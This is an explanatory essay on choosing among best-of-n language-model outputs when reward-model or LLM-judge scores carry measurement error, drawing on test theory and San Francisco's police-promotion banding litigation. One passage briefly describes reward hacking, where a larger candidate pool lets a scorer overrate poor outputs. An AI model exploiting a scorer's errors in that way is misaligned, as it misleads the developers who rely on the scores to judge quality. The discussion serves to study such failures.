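# Selecting among candidate outputs when the scoring model has known measurement error

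## Best-of-n, reward models and the error in a score

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model writes n answers to one prompt, a scoring model scores each one, and the user receives the highest-scoring answer. The scoring model is usually a reward model, which developers have trained to rate the quality of text. How well the method works depends on the accuracy of the scores, which contain errors. Developers can often estimate the typical size of these errors. When the scores of the leading answers differ by less than that, the top score is only weak evidence that its answer is the best one.

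Employers who use tests to hire faced the same problem decades earlier. An applicant with 91 points on an exam may well be no better than an applicant with 89, because both might have scored differently on another day. Since 1991, psychologists, employers and courts have argued over whether to hire strictly in order of score (top-down selection) or to treat scores within the margin of error as equal (a band) and choose among those applicants in some other way. They could draw on a well-developed theory of measurement error. Its formulas can be adapted to reward models in a line or two, but they assume that an error would change on a second try, which fits reward models poorly.

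### How the selection works and who uses it

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) defines best-of-n as drawing n candidate outputs independently from the language model for a prompt x, computing a reward r(x, y) for each output y, and returning the output with the highest reward. Reranking is the more general operation of ordering a fixed set of outputs by score. Best-of-n keeps only the top-ranked output.

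Increasing n raises the expected best score, but with diminishing returns. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 4 outputs scores on average about 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 about 1.8 and the best of 64 about 2.3. Jacobson and colleagues therefore draw a small first batch and add a second only when the best reward so far is low and the server is fast enough. In a system like that, an error in the score affects both how many outputs are drawn and which one is selected.

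Several products already select among parallel attempts. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, added a judge in version 2.2 in December 2025. When a user runs several agents on one task, the judge compares the finished solutions, recommends one and explains why. Cursor 3 added a best-of-n command in April 2026 that, according to the user notes *Cursor Multi Agents*, runs a task on several models at once and compares the outcomes. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has left the choice to the user. The forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously* quotes OpenAI's announcement, which invited users to explore several responses and pick the best approach. The July 2026 blog post *PatchFusion and the Pass@k-to-Pass@1 Problem* also describes manual selection in Codex, from one to four attempts per task.

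Researchers use a wider range of selectors. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) lists majority votes, reward models, verifiers and process reward models, and attributes their appeal to leaving the generator unchanged and using extra computation only for sampling and choosing. Anthropic's researchers described similar options, including a vote, a second copy of the model and a learned scoring function, in a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling*. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) applies selection within a long task. At every turn, a separate model picks one of several candidate actions before the agent acts, so one run contains many selections, each with its own chance of error.

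### What a reward model learns from

Developers usually build a reward model by replacing the final layer of a language model, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number. They then train the model on comparisons, because people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added a note to check recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer.

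Training turns many such choices into scores by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking by paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Under the formula, two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. An answer whose reward is one unit higher than the other's has a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and a two-unit lead raises that chance to 88 percent. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

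Only the difference r(A) − r(B) appears in the formula, so adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Jacobson and colleagues warn that raw scores are not comparable from one prompt to the next. They convert each reward into the share of fresh outputs to the same prompt that would score lower. The lack of a common scale also makes it harder to attach a margin of error to a score, because an error of four points on one prompt need not mean the same as four points on another.

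The comparisons are also noisy. Annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, as Liu and colleagues stress, but the standard formula assumes that they all share one underlying scale. Some developers replace the annotators with a language model, which is cheaper but adds that model's biases. Others skip preference training and instruct a language model, called an LLM judge, to grade the outputs. In best-of-n, an LLM judge does the same job as a reward model. For mathematics and code, a program can often check correctness directly, but not tone or helpfulness.

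### True score, reliability and two standard errors

Classical test theory splits an observed score X into a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

In testing, the true score is the average a person would get over endless repetitions of the test. For candidate outputs, take it to be the quality that developers want the reward model to measure. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true scores, so it runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). It is also the square of the correlation between observed and true scores. Two further quantities follow from it:

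SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

SED = SEM × √2

The standard error of measurement (SEM) is the typical size of the error in one score. The standard error of the difference (SED) is the typical size of the error in the gap between two scores. The SED is larger than the SEM because both scores contribute an error. Its formula assumes the two errors are independent.

If a pool of sixteen outputs to one prompt has a score standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.84, the standard error of measurement (SEM) is 10 × √0.16 = 4 points. The standard error of the difference between two scores (SED) is 4 × 1.414, or about 5.7 points. The 95 percent band is 1.96 times the SED, or 11.1 points, so two outputs with the same true score would have observed scores within 11.1 points of each other 95 percent of the time.

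If scores are normally distributed, the top five outputs in such a pool lie on average 17.7, 12.8, 9.9, 7.6 and 5.7 points above the mean. A band of 11.1 points below the top score extends down to 6.6 points above the mean, so in a typical pool the top four outputs count as equal and the fifth falls just outside the band.

In this pool, the winner's score overstates its true quality by about 2.8 points on average, because outputs whose errors raise their scores are more likely to come first. When the gap between the top two scores is average, the runner-up is actually better about 22 percent of the time. Even so, picking the top-scoring output achieves about 92 percent of the improvement over a random pick that a perfect scorer would achieve.

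The reliability of 0.84 depends on the pool as well as on the reward model. If the same model, with the same SEM of 4, scores sixteen more similar outputs whose scores have a standard deviation of 5, reliability drops to 1 − 16/25, or 0.36, although the model is just as accurate. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) reports simulations in which the judge's error rate was fixed at 4.72 percent, and the spread of the answers alone moved KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient for yes-or-no items, from 0.01 to 0.68. A reliability figure from a mixed benchmark is therefore of little use for sixteen similar answers to one question.

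### Error in a scorer that returns the same number every time

An applicant who sits a parallel exam next week gets a different mark, but an ordinary reward model gives the same text the same score every time. Estimating its error from repeated scoring would therefore give a reliability of 1, an SEM of 0 and a band of zero width, even though the model plainly makes mistakes. To know the error, evaluators have to vary something or compare the scores with an outside standard.

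Developers can train several reward models on the same kind of comparisons, with different random starting points or different subsets of the data, and measure how far the scores for one output spread. The spread shows how much a score depends on chance differences in training, and it can vary from output to output. Averaging the models, a remedy that Liu and colleagues describe, makes the choice less sensitive to the quirks of any single one. But errors that all the models share don't affect the spread. If the annotators were biased toward long answers, every model will overrate them.

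Rerunning an LLM judge on the same output is another way to estimate its noise, because the judge can sample its answer with some randomness. Ten runs give ten scores and a standard deviation, and averaging k runs divides that noise by √k. These reruns are inexpensive but measure little of the judge's error. Zhu points out that reruns under a fixed prompt capture only the sampling noise; in a small pilot with 20 answers, two runs gave identical scores.

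Changing the wording of the judge's instructions gets closer to what testers mean by a parallel form. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, do this with seven judges at temperature 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness. They add typos, line breaks and synonyms to the instructions and fit a statistical model that separates the effect of the wording from the quality of the text. They take a reliability of 0.7 to mean that 70 percent of the variation in scores comes from real differences in quality and 30 percent from error, and they treat a lower value as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge. Zhu objects to ruling out a model this way, and the objection looks right because the value still depends on how much the texts in the sample differ in quality.

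The remaining option is to compare scores with labels from people or from a program that can verify the answer. This check costs the most and is the only one that can expose every kind of mistake. Two experiments show how much the result can vary.

Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, grade 210 short science answers against ten-item checklists. The answers were assembled from prepared parts, so the correct verdicts contained no annotation error. On the 180 answers with usable output, the judge's totals correlated with the correct totals at 0.92. The square of this correlation is 0.85, almost exactly the reliability of the sixteen-output pool. However, the task was easy, closer to spotting sentences than to weighing arguments, and the correlation combines answers to thirteen questions.

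Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, ran a test much closer to real use, with 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and four candidate answers per prompt. GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 to 100 at temperature 0. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 across the whole dataset, which many teams would accept, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among answers to a single prompt. Selecting by these scores achieved 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

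Squaring 0.27 gives a rough reliability of 0.07. A pool with a standard deviation of 10 would then have an SEM of 9.6 points and a 95 percent band of almost 27 points, wide enough to include thirteen of the sixteen outputs. This probably underestimates the judge's reliability, because errors in the reference labels also lower the estimate. Still, the pool with reliability 0.84 is a favourable case for best-of-n.

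Much of what looked like error in the judge in Landesberg's experiment came from asking it for a number. The judge used only about 20 distinct values, and 67 percent of pairs tied. In effect, the system grouped answers into bands and often chose at random within them, though no one had decided it should do either. When the same judge compared answers two at a time, ties fell from 60 to 4 percent, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21 to 61 percent. Some easy control pairs inflate both figures, but the comparison between them is fair.

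### Random error, bias and low validity

Random error, which the SEM describes, moves scores up and down without a pattern, and averaging over enough repetitions removes it. Systematic bias moves the scores of certain outputs in one direction on every repetition. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4 percent of the checklist items that an answer lacked and rejected only 0.1 percent of those it contained. It gave one answer about refrigerators credit for the expansion valve, although the answer never mentions a valve.

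A bias that raised every output's score by the same amount would do no harm in best-of-n, because the ranking would stay the same, but it would do a lot of harm with a fixed pass mark. Zhu's judge raises the scores of weak answers more, because they have more missing items that it can credit by mistake. At the measured error rates, an answer with five of the ten items gains about half a point on average, and an answer with nine gains about a tenth. The errors also clustered, with five of the 130 checklist items in the test accounting for 25 of the 85 mistakes.

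Low validity means that the score tracks something other than quality. A judge that counted words would have no random error, but it would measure quality badly. Real reward models have milder versions of the same defect. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive and overlong outputs that score well but that people rate poorly.

Classical test theory defines the true score as the average over repeated measurements, so it counts the effects of bias and low validity as part of the true score. For a candidate output, the true score should be its quality, and any difference between the reward and that quality is error. A standard error of measurement (SEM) estimated from reruns, or from disagreement between models, therefore leaves out the error that repeats across those runs or models.

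*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a study of how to divide computation between generating and checking outputs, warns that verifiers' mistakes are not independent. If two outputs in the sixteen-output pool share half their error variance, say because both make the same false claim and the judge accepts it, the shared error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the SED falls from 5.7 to 4 points. If two judges share a blind spot, however, their agreement makes the error look smaller without reducing it.

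Accuracy on pairs can also overstate how well a judge selects from a larger pool. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of judges for research agents, found that accuracy drops when the judge has to find the one sound output among four to seven flawed alternatives instead of comparing it with one at a time. A drop is expected, since a judge that is right 90 percent of the time against each of five rivals, with independent errors, ranks the sound output above all five only 59 percent of the time. A larger pool also gives the reward model more chances to overrate an output badly, and when that makes true quality fall as n grows, it is reward hacking.

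### The rules and what to ask of them

Anyone who knows the error in the scores, even roughly, has a choice of rules:

- Top-score selection returns the output with the highest score, however small its lead.
- A band with a secondary criterion treats all outputs within a set distance of the top (11.1 points in the sixteen-output pool) as equal and chooses among them by something other than the score.
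- A band with a lottery forms the same group and draws one output from it at random.
- A penalised score subtracts from each score a multiple of that output's own uncertainty, and the highest result wins.

An employer who hires many people has to decide whether the band slides down the list as its top scorers leave it, as San Francisco's police department did. Best-of-n keeps one output, so the question doesn't arise. According to a Cursor employee on the company's forum, Cursor's judge checks whether solutions are correct and does not specifically optimise for code size, style or cost, so any of these could serve as a secondary criterion for choosing between solutions that the judge can't reliably tell apart. Unlike the other rules, the penalised score needs a separate error estimate for each output. If every output has the same SEM of 4, the penalty lowers all sixteen scores equally and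 doesn't change which output wins.

Efficiency means the average true quality of what a rule returns, for a given number of outputs. In hiring, its counterpart is the later job performance of the people hired. On a valid test, top-down selection does best by this measure despite the error, because expected performance rises with the score. Personnel psychologists disagree about how much performance is lost by using a band and whether other goals justify the loss.

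In hiring, a measurement error can be unfair to the applicant who loses a job because of it. When a reward model selects among outputs, fairness depends on whether its errors fall mostly on one group's dialect or opinions, and whether users from that group get worse answers as a result.

Robustness is how well a rule works when the estimate of the error is wrong. The sixteen-output example assumes that errors are normally distributed with the same spread for every output. A reward model that is usually accurate but occasionally overrates a bad answer by a wide margin could have the same SEM of 4, and the top-score rule would pick that answer whenever it was in the pool.

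## San Francisco's police promotions: a band of scores treated as equal

In November 1992 a federal appeals court allowed San Francisco to fill some police promotions from a band of exam scores instead of strictly in order of score. The opinion in *Officers for Justice v. Civil Service Commission* (Wallace, 1992) gives the band's formula, width and number of candidates. It also records the argument defenders of top-score selection would make today, that the higher scorer is still more likely to be the better choice.

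### The decree and the examinations

In 1973, a group called Officers for Justice sued over race and sex discrimination in the department, as Judge Noonan recounted in another appeal. Peckham (1979), in *Officers for Justice v. Civ. Serv. Comm*, described almost six years of litigation, including a tentative settlement that collapsed. In March 1979 the district court approved a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The city agreed to try to appoint women and minorities as sergeants and assistant inspectors in proportion to their share of the qualified applicants. It also accepted a long-term goal of 45 percent minority officers.

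The decree barred selection procedures with an adverse impact on women or minorities unless the city could prove them valid. A procedure has an adverse impact when one group passes at a substantially lower rate than another. *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (Cascio and Aguinis, 2001) explains that, under the federal rule of thumb, a gap is generally not substantial if the lower rate is at least four-fifths of the higher one.

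The city had already tried to reduce an earlier exam's adverse impact on minorities by changing the weights of its parts, but the appeals court ruled that choosing weights by their results was unlawful discrimination. The district court then ordered new exams. The city hired outside test developers, but the exams of November and December 1989 again had an adverse impact on minorities.

This time the city left the scores unchanged but proposed a new way to use them. It would make 100 promotions top-down, as the district court had ordered, and 15 more from a band, so 87 percent of the promotions would still follow the exam ranking however badly the band worked.

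### Computing the band and sliding it down

The plan has the same steps as a method that the psychologists Cascio, Outtz, Zedeck and Goldstein published in 1991. Aguinis, Cortina and Goldberg (1998), in *A New Procedure for Computing Equivalence Bands in Personnel Selection*, restate its formula:

band width = C × SED

The SED is the standard error of the difference, and C sets the confidence level: 1.96 gives a 95 percent band and 1.00 a 68 percent band. The method then runs as follows:

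1. Compute the width from the standard deviation and reliability of the exam scores.
2. Put the upper end of the band at the highest score on the list. Everyone within the band counts as equal on what the exam measures.
3. Choose among those candidates by secondary criteria, such as experience or the diversity of the workforce.
4. When the top scorer leaves the list, move the band down so that it starts at the highest remaining score.

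Suppose seven candidates for sergeant scored 92, 91, 90, 89, 88, 87 and 86, and the band is 4 points wide, so it runs from 92 down to 88. If the city promotes the candidate with 89, the band stays where it is, because the candidate with 92 has not yet been promoted. Once the city promotes the candidate with 92, the band runs from 91 to 87, and the candidate with 87 becomes eligible.

If the city passes over the top scorer, the band therefore stays where it is, and the city cannot promote anyone more than 4 points below that person first. Wallace presented this as the plan's protection for high scorers. The plan treats a candidate 3.9 points behind the leader as an equal, but not one 4.1 points behind. According to *Evaluating the Logical Critique of Banding*, the psychologist Frank Schmidt called this inconsistency a fatal logical flaw in 1991.

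A fixed band doesn't move until it is empty. In the example, the city would have to promote all five candidates who scored 88 to 92 before it could consider the candidate who scored 87. Everyone in the earlier bands gets promoted, so the secondary criteria matter only in the last band, where there are more candidates than places. With a sliding band, these criteria can influence every pick.

Choosing at random within bands lowers the average score of the people selected. In *Adverse Impact and Utility*, Igou, Girardot and colleagues (2018) applied eight selection rules to results from two cities' police entrance exams, selecting about a fifth of the candidates. In the first city, top-down selection gave an average score 1.74 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.66 for random choice within fixed bands and 1.54 for random choice within sliding bands. In the second city, the averages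 for the same three rules were 1.58, 1.41 and 1.33.

Igou and colleagues also tested a sliding band that takes minority candidates first and otherwise goes by score, which is close to San Francisco's original plan. The average exam score of those selected was 1.59 in the first city and 1.43 in the second. The number of Black candidates selected rose from 37 to 50 in the first city and from 36 to 40 in the second. The researchers assumed a correlation of 0.375 between exam scores and job performance, so the loss of 0.15 in the first city would lower expected performance by about 0.06 standard deviations. That loss is small, but it would recur with each hire if the rule were applied to all of them.

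### What the 4.0 points imply

Wallace wrote that the city multiplied the standard error of measurement (SEM) by 1.96. The published method multiplies the SED by C, which makes the band 1.41 times as wide for the same exam. The two readings imply different amounts of error in the exams:

| Exam | Band width | Candidates in the band | SEM if the width is 1.96 × SEM | SEM if the width is 1.96 × SED |
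|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergeant | 4.0 points | 52 of 747 (7.0%) | 2.04 points | 1.44 points |
| Assistant inspector | 5.48 points | 71 of 831 (8.5%) | 2.80 points | 1.98 points |

The opinion omits the exams' standard deviation and reliability, so we can't calculate which reading is right. Both formulas were in use, and *Gatewood & Feild (2001) Ch 6*, a set of notes on a personnel textbook, lists them side by side. James Outtz, one of the four psychologists behind the 1991 method, later recommended the SED version to San Francisco for its fire department, so Wallace may have shortened the description.

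If the city used the SEM, its band was narrower than the 95 percent band it claimed. A gap of 4.0 points would equal 1.39 SEDs, which gives an 83 percent band. The 95 percent bands would have been 5.7 points wide for sergeants and 7.7 for assistant inspectors. The mistake would have favoured the union, because fewer candidates would have counted as equal to the top scorer.

Gasperson (2010), in *Corrections to twenty years of banding*, argued that the usual calculation of the SEM is wrong for setting bands and that users overlook regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme scores to score closer to average next time. Correcting for both changed some selection decisions in Gasperson's comparison.

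The formula's bigger omission is job performance. Two candidates in the same band are hard to tell apart on what the exam measures, but Aguinis and colleagues point out that few such tests explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance. They propose computing the band on performance ratings and then working back to the exam scores that predict ratings within it.

Their example is a job interview with a top score of 5. With C set to 1, everyone who scored 4.19 or higher counts as equivalent in predicted performance. Under the 1991 formula, with the same C and the interview's reliability of 0.88 and standard deviation of 0.60, the band starts at 4.71. In *A Clarifying Note on Differences*, a reply to critics, Aguinis, Cortina and Goldberg (2000) recommended the 1991 formula only when employers have no performance data.

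For a reward model, the equivalent of performance ratings is human judgements of quality. A band computed from reruns of an LLM judge also leaves these judgements out.

### Choosing among the officers in the band

San Francisco first proposed to choose candidates within the band by race alone. It would promote the minority candidates, then the highest remaining scorers until the band slid down far enough to include more minority candidates. After hearing five experts over two and a half days, the district court accepted banding and the city's calculation of the band's width. It rejected race as the sole criterion, citing earlier limits on race-conscious remedies. The judge suggested a plan like one that another appeals court had approved for Bridgeport, Connecticut.

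The city then added professional conduct, education, and training and experience to the list. Race remained one factor among several. The district court accepted this version, and the appeals court affirmed, relying on the department's history of discrimination and the continuing shortage of minority officers.

*Officers for Justice* is weak authority on whether the Civil Rights Act of 1991 permits race as a secondary criterion, because the court left that question open. The Act forbids employers to adjust test scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter test results because of race. The union argued that the band broke this rule, but only in its reply brief, and the court refused to consider an argument raised so late.

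San Francisco dropped race from the criteria when it adopted a sliding band for fire promotions in 2003. By then, California's constitution prohibited racial preferences in public employment. The new rule required job-related criteria, such as experience, training and employment history, and the city's civil service commission had to approve them before the job was advertised. The case over the rule reached the Supreme Court of California in *S.F. Fire Fighters v. S.F.* (2006).

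One commissioner doubted that a band would help minority candidates if race was not among the criteria. Outtz replied that, in his experience, job-related criteria did increase diversity. The court called this an empirical question and did not try to settle it. The doubt seems justified, because a band only makes more people eligible. Who benefits depends on how the eligible candidates compare on the secondary criteria, and a criterion such as experience could favour the same group as the exam.

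### The union's case for the higher score

The police union granted that candidates would get different scores if they retook the exam. But it argued that any two candidates would be more likely to keep their order than to switch, so top-down promotion would select better officers.

This is correct as a claim about two candidates known only by their scores. Take an exam with a reliability of 0.84 and normally distributed scores and errors. A candidate who leads by one SED has an 82 percent chance of having the higher true score and a 73 percent chance of scoring higher on a second exam. If the lead is the full width of a 95 percent band, those chances are 96 and 89 percent. Two candidates whose scores are not significantly different can therefore be far from equally likely to be the better one. Cascio himself, writing with Aguinis in 2001, warned more generally that failing to detect a difference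 does not show that there is none.

The appeals court relied instead on federal guidelines, which direct an employer to prefer the procedure with less adverse impact when two are "substantially equally valid". The district court had heard evidence that exam scores predict job performance imprecisely, and that a band with secondary criteria might make the best candidates more likely to be promoted. It found the band at least substantially as valid as rank order. Wallace asked only whether that finding was clearly wrong, and held that it was not.

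The two positions are compatible because the union compared candidates by score alone, while the city would also consider their conduct, education and experience. The band can beat top-down selection only if those criteria predict future performance well enough. The opinion includes no measurement of their predictive value, so it supports the plan's legality much more strongly than its efficiency.

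The main dispute in the fire department's case was over the band's width. Paul Hoffman, an expert who spoke before the commission, objected that the 95 percent level belongs in scientific experiments, where researchers need high certainty. He put the planned exam's reliability at 0.6, which at that level would treat candidates 17 points apart as equal. He preferred a 50 percent level, which would cut the band to about 6 points. Outtz answered that the reliability would be considerably higher and that even a valid exam covers only part of the job.

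Bands widen quickly as reliability falls. According to *Potential Effects of Banding as a Function of Test Reliability*, bands at moderate to low reliability are likely to exceed the standard deviation of the scores and include much of the applicant pool. By the formula, a 95 percent band exceeds one standard deviation when reliability is below about 0.87, a level many useful tests don't reach.

The Supreme Court of California treated the confidence level as a policy choice, because a wide band risks promoting an unqualified candidate and a narrow one risks excluding a qualified one. The justices found the city's preference reasonable, but they ruled only that the city could adopt the rule without submitting it to arbitration. They did not decide that the band was better than the union's alternative, which would have considered candidates with the five highest scores.

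### One output to return

In the sixteen-output pool, the first two steps give the familiar 11.1-point band with the top four outputs in it.

If a system had to return several outputs, such as three drafts for a user to compare, the band could slide. Once the top output was chosen, the band would run from the second output, 12.8 points above the pool's mean, down to 1.7 points above it, and the outputs ranked second to seventh would all be eligible. Best-of-n returns only one output, so the band never slides, and fixed and sliding bands give the same result. The procedure reduces to making a shortlist and then choosing from it by some other criterion.

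Selecting a single output also lacks two of San Francisco's safeguards. The city filled 100 places in order of score before it used the band, whereas here the band decides the only place. An officer who was passed over also stayed at the top of the list and might be promoted next, while an output that is passed over is discarded.

The result then depends heavily on the secondary criterion. Suppose that a developer chooses the cheapest or shortest output on the list, and that cost and length have nothing to do with quality. The average true quality of the returned output falls as the band widens:

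| Band | Width | Outputs on the shortlist | Average true quality above the pool's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent level | 3.8 points | 1 | 14.8 points |
| 1 × SED | 5.7 points | 2 | 12.8 points |
| 1.96 × SEM | 7.8 points | 3 | 11.3 points |
| 1.96 × SED | 11.1 points | 4 | 10.1 points |

At Hoffman's 50 percent level, the shortlist typically has one output, so the rule is the same as top-score selection. At 95 percent, the developer gives up 4.7 points of quality for a cheaper or shorter answer. That may be a good trade, but calling the four outputs "equal" hides the loss of quality.

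In this pool, a secondary criterion that tracks quality could improve on top-score selection by at most 1.4 points on average, because even a perfect choice among all sixteen outputs would average only 16.2 points above the mean. The developer would risk losing 4.7 points for that gain.

With a weak scorer, by contrast, treating the outputs in the band as equal can gain more than it loses. For example, thirteen of the sixteen outputs would fall within the 95 percent band for Landesberg's judge. The top-scoring output would be only about 1.2 points better than average, while a perfect choice would be 4.7 points better. Ignoring the score inside the band would lose about 1 point, and a good secondary criterion could gain up to 3.4.

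## The dispute over whether bands make sense

Frank Schmidt attacked banding in 1991, the year its inventors proposed it, in *Why All Banding Procedures Are Logically Flawed*. He and John Hunter followed it in 1995 with *The Fatal Internal Contradiction in Banding*. The inventors called one of their replies *Why Do "Testing Experts" Have Such Limited Vision?* The dispute was partly about logic, since it is odd to call unequal scores equal, and partly about results, since an employer who does so may hire weaker candidates. The logical objection matters less than those titles suggest, but the loss in candidate quality can be large, and anyone who knows the reliability of the scores can estimate it.

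### Large gaps inside the band, small gaps at its edge

Schmidt objected that an employer who uses a band ignores large score gaps inside it but acts on tiny ones at its edge. In the sixteen-output pool, where the band is 11.1 points wide, the first and fourth outputs are typically about 10 points apart but count as equal. The fourth and fifth are only 1.9 points apart, yet the fourth is eligible and the fifth is not.

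*Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a set of class notes on the debate, gives a harsher version of the objection. If scores that don't differ significantly must count as equal, the fifth output has to join the band because it doesn't differ significantly from the fourth, and the sixth has to join because it doesn't differ significantly from the fifth. Neighbouring outputs in a typical pool are never more than about 5 points apart, so every output eventually joins the band. The last output then counts as equal to the first, which scored 35 points higher, and the score can't be used to select among them.

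The trouble comes from reading "not significantly different" as "equal". If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C, but A can differ significantly from C even when neither differs significantly from B. A significance test limits how often someone reports a difference that doesn't exist, in this case to 5 percent, but not how often they miss a real one. If the true quality of two outputs differs by 5.7 points, which is one standard error of the difference (SED), the test misses the difference about five times out of six, because their scores must be more than 11.1 points apart to count as significantly different.

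The proposal for the band made a slightly weaker claim than equality. In a passage that Aguinis and colleagues quote, it described everyone in the band as "relatively equally qualified, within the limits of measurement error". The rule can also be stated without a contradiction if it makes a candidate eligible when the score does not differ significantly from the top score. The fifth output fails that test, however close its score is to the fourth's. This stops the chain, but it doesn't explain why an employer should disregard the differences among the candidates who pass.

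Kevin Murphy and Brett Myors answered Schmidt in 1995 in *Evaluating the Logical Critique of Banding*. They agreed that bands are inconsistent in the way Schmidt described, but argued that it makes no sense to reject bands for this while accepting the many other measurement and decision systems in the behavioural sciences that have the same inconsistency. With letter grades, for example, students who score 80 and 89 both get a B, while a student who scores 90 gets an A.

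That is a good answer to the word "fatal", but it defends bands less well than grades, because a school that must decide who passes has to draw a line somewhere and an employer with a ranked list doesn't. Top-score selection also acts on tiny gaps, choosing an output with 91.2 points over one with 91.1. But two outputs that close have almost the same expected quality, so choosing the wrong one loses little. The sharp edge of a band is mostly harmless for the same reason, and the loss in quality comes from ignoring a 10-point gap.

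### Why the highest score is the best bet

The argument for strict ranking starts from the equation X = T + E. Suppose that errors average zero, have nothing to do with true quality, and follow the same normal distribution for every output, independently of one another. Suppose also that true quality is normally distributed. The best estimate of T for a given score X then lies on a straight line, whose slope is the covariance of T and X divided by the variance of X. Because E is unrelated to T, that covariance is simply the variance of T. The slope is therefore the variance of T divided by the variance of X, which is the definition of reliability:

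expected T = M + reliability × (X − M)

M is the mean score of the pool. *Standard Error of Measurement* (Harvill, 1991), a teaching module for people who interpret tests, gives the example of Bill, a fifth-grader who scores 79 percent in mathematics. The reference group's mean is 73 and the reliability is 0.93, so Bill's estimated true score is 78.6.

The formula moves all the estimates toward the mean, more so when the error is larger, but keeps them in the same order. As long as reliability is above zero, a higher score means a higher expected true score, so no rule that uses only the scores can do better on average than taking the top one.

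With a reliability of 0.84, the leading outputs in the sixteen-output pool look like this:

| Rank | Score above the mean | Expected true quality above the mean | Expected loss if returned instead of the top output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.7 | 14.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 10.8 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 6.4 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 10.0 |

The same assumptions give the chance that the higher-scoring of two outputs is really the better one. It is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of this value:

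√reliability × (lead / SED)

A 2-point lead is right about 63 percent of the time (0.92 × 2 / 5.7 = 0.32), compared with 82 percent for a lead of one SED. Both leads fall well inside the 95 percent band, and a developer who ignores them loses usable information. Even for a scorer as weak as Landesberg's judge, with a reliability of about 0.07, a lead of one SED is right 60 percent of the time, although one SED for that judge is almost 14 points.

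True quality, T, does not have to be normally distributed. If the errors are normal with equal variance, the slope of expected T at any score equals the variance of T given that score divided by the error variance, so it is never negative.

The assumptions about the errors matter more. If the errors differ in size between outputs, an output with a slightly lower but more certain score can be the better choice. If large errors are common enough, an extremely high score can be evidence against an output.

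The score must also be the only thing the developer knows about the outputs. Suppose two language models write the candidates, and the second model's answers average 10 points worse. The scorer's reliability is 0.84 within each model's answers. One answer from the first model scores 12 points above that model's mean, and one from the second scores 13 points above the first model's mean. Adjusting each score toward the mean of the model that wrote the answer puts the estimates at 10.1 and 9.3 points above the first model's mean, so the lower-scoring answer is the better choice.

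Finally, the proof concerns only average quality. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) notes that personnel specialists traditionally ranked applicants by predicted performance without calculating what the extra performance cost. That is a serious omission for an employer or an army. It matters less in best-of-n, because the system has already generated all sixteen outputs by the time it chooses. The outputs can still differ in what it takes to use them, such as reading time or the expense of running code.

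### What a random pick costs

A developer who draws at random from the top four outputs loses 4.7 points, almost a third of the benefit of best-of-n. Taking the top-scoring output from only five or six would do about as well, so the developer generates ten extra outputs for no benefit.

A low pass mark loses far more of the benefit. If a developer discards only the three lowest-scoring outputs and picks at random from the other thirteen, the pick averages 2.6 points above the mean, so more than four-fifths of the benefit is lost.

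Choosing at random within bands loses a smaller share of the value of selection when an employer hires many people. Igou and colleagues put dollar values on their comparison of selection rules for two police exams, assuming that one standard deviation of job performance is worth $23,670 a year. In the first city, top-down selection was worth $15,415 per hire per year, random choice within fixed bands $14,705 and random choice within sliding bands $13,639, so the two banding methods lost about 5 and 12 percent. The dollar amounts are doubtful, because a normal distribution would give the top fifth an average score of 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, and the slides give 1.74. The exam scores were either far from normal or standardised in some unusual way. But the percentages are plausible, because a department that hires a fifth of its applicants takes most of the people in its highest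 bands anyway, whereas best-of-n takes only one candidate.

The loss from ignoring score differences within a band is also greater when the test predicts performance better. Aguinis and colleagues cite calculations by the statistician B. R. Siskin, who compared the top and bottom scorers within one band. He assumed a test reliability of 0.80, a band two SEDs wide and a performance measure of middling quality. The expected gap in job performance was 0.59 standard deviations when the test's validity (the correlation between test scores and performance) was 0.70, and 0.25 when it was 0.30.

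Other researchers studied how banding affects who gets hired. Simulations have compared it with rank-order selection since the dispute began, starting with *A Monte Carlo examination of banding and rank order methods* (1991). Murphy's 1994 analysis, *Potential Effects of Banding as a Function of Test Reliability*, found a problem at high reliability as well as at low. When reliability is high, the band can be narrower than the gap between two groups' average scores, so banding may not reduce adverse impact much, even if the employer always favours the lower-scoring group within the band.

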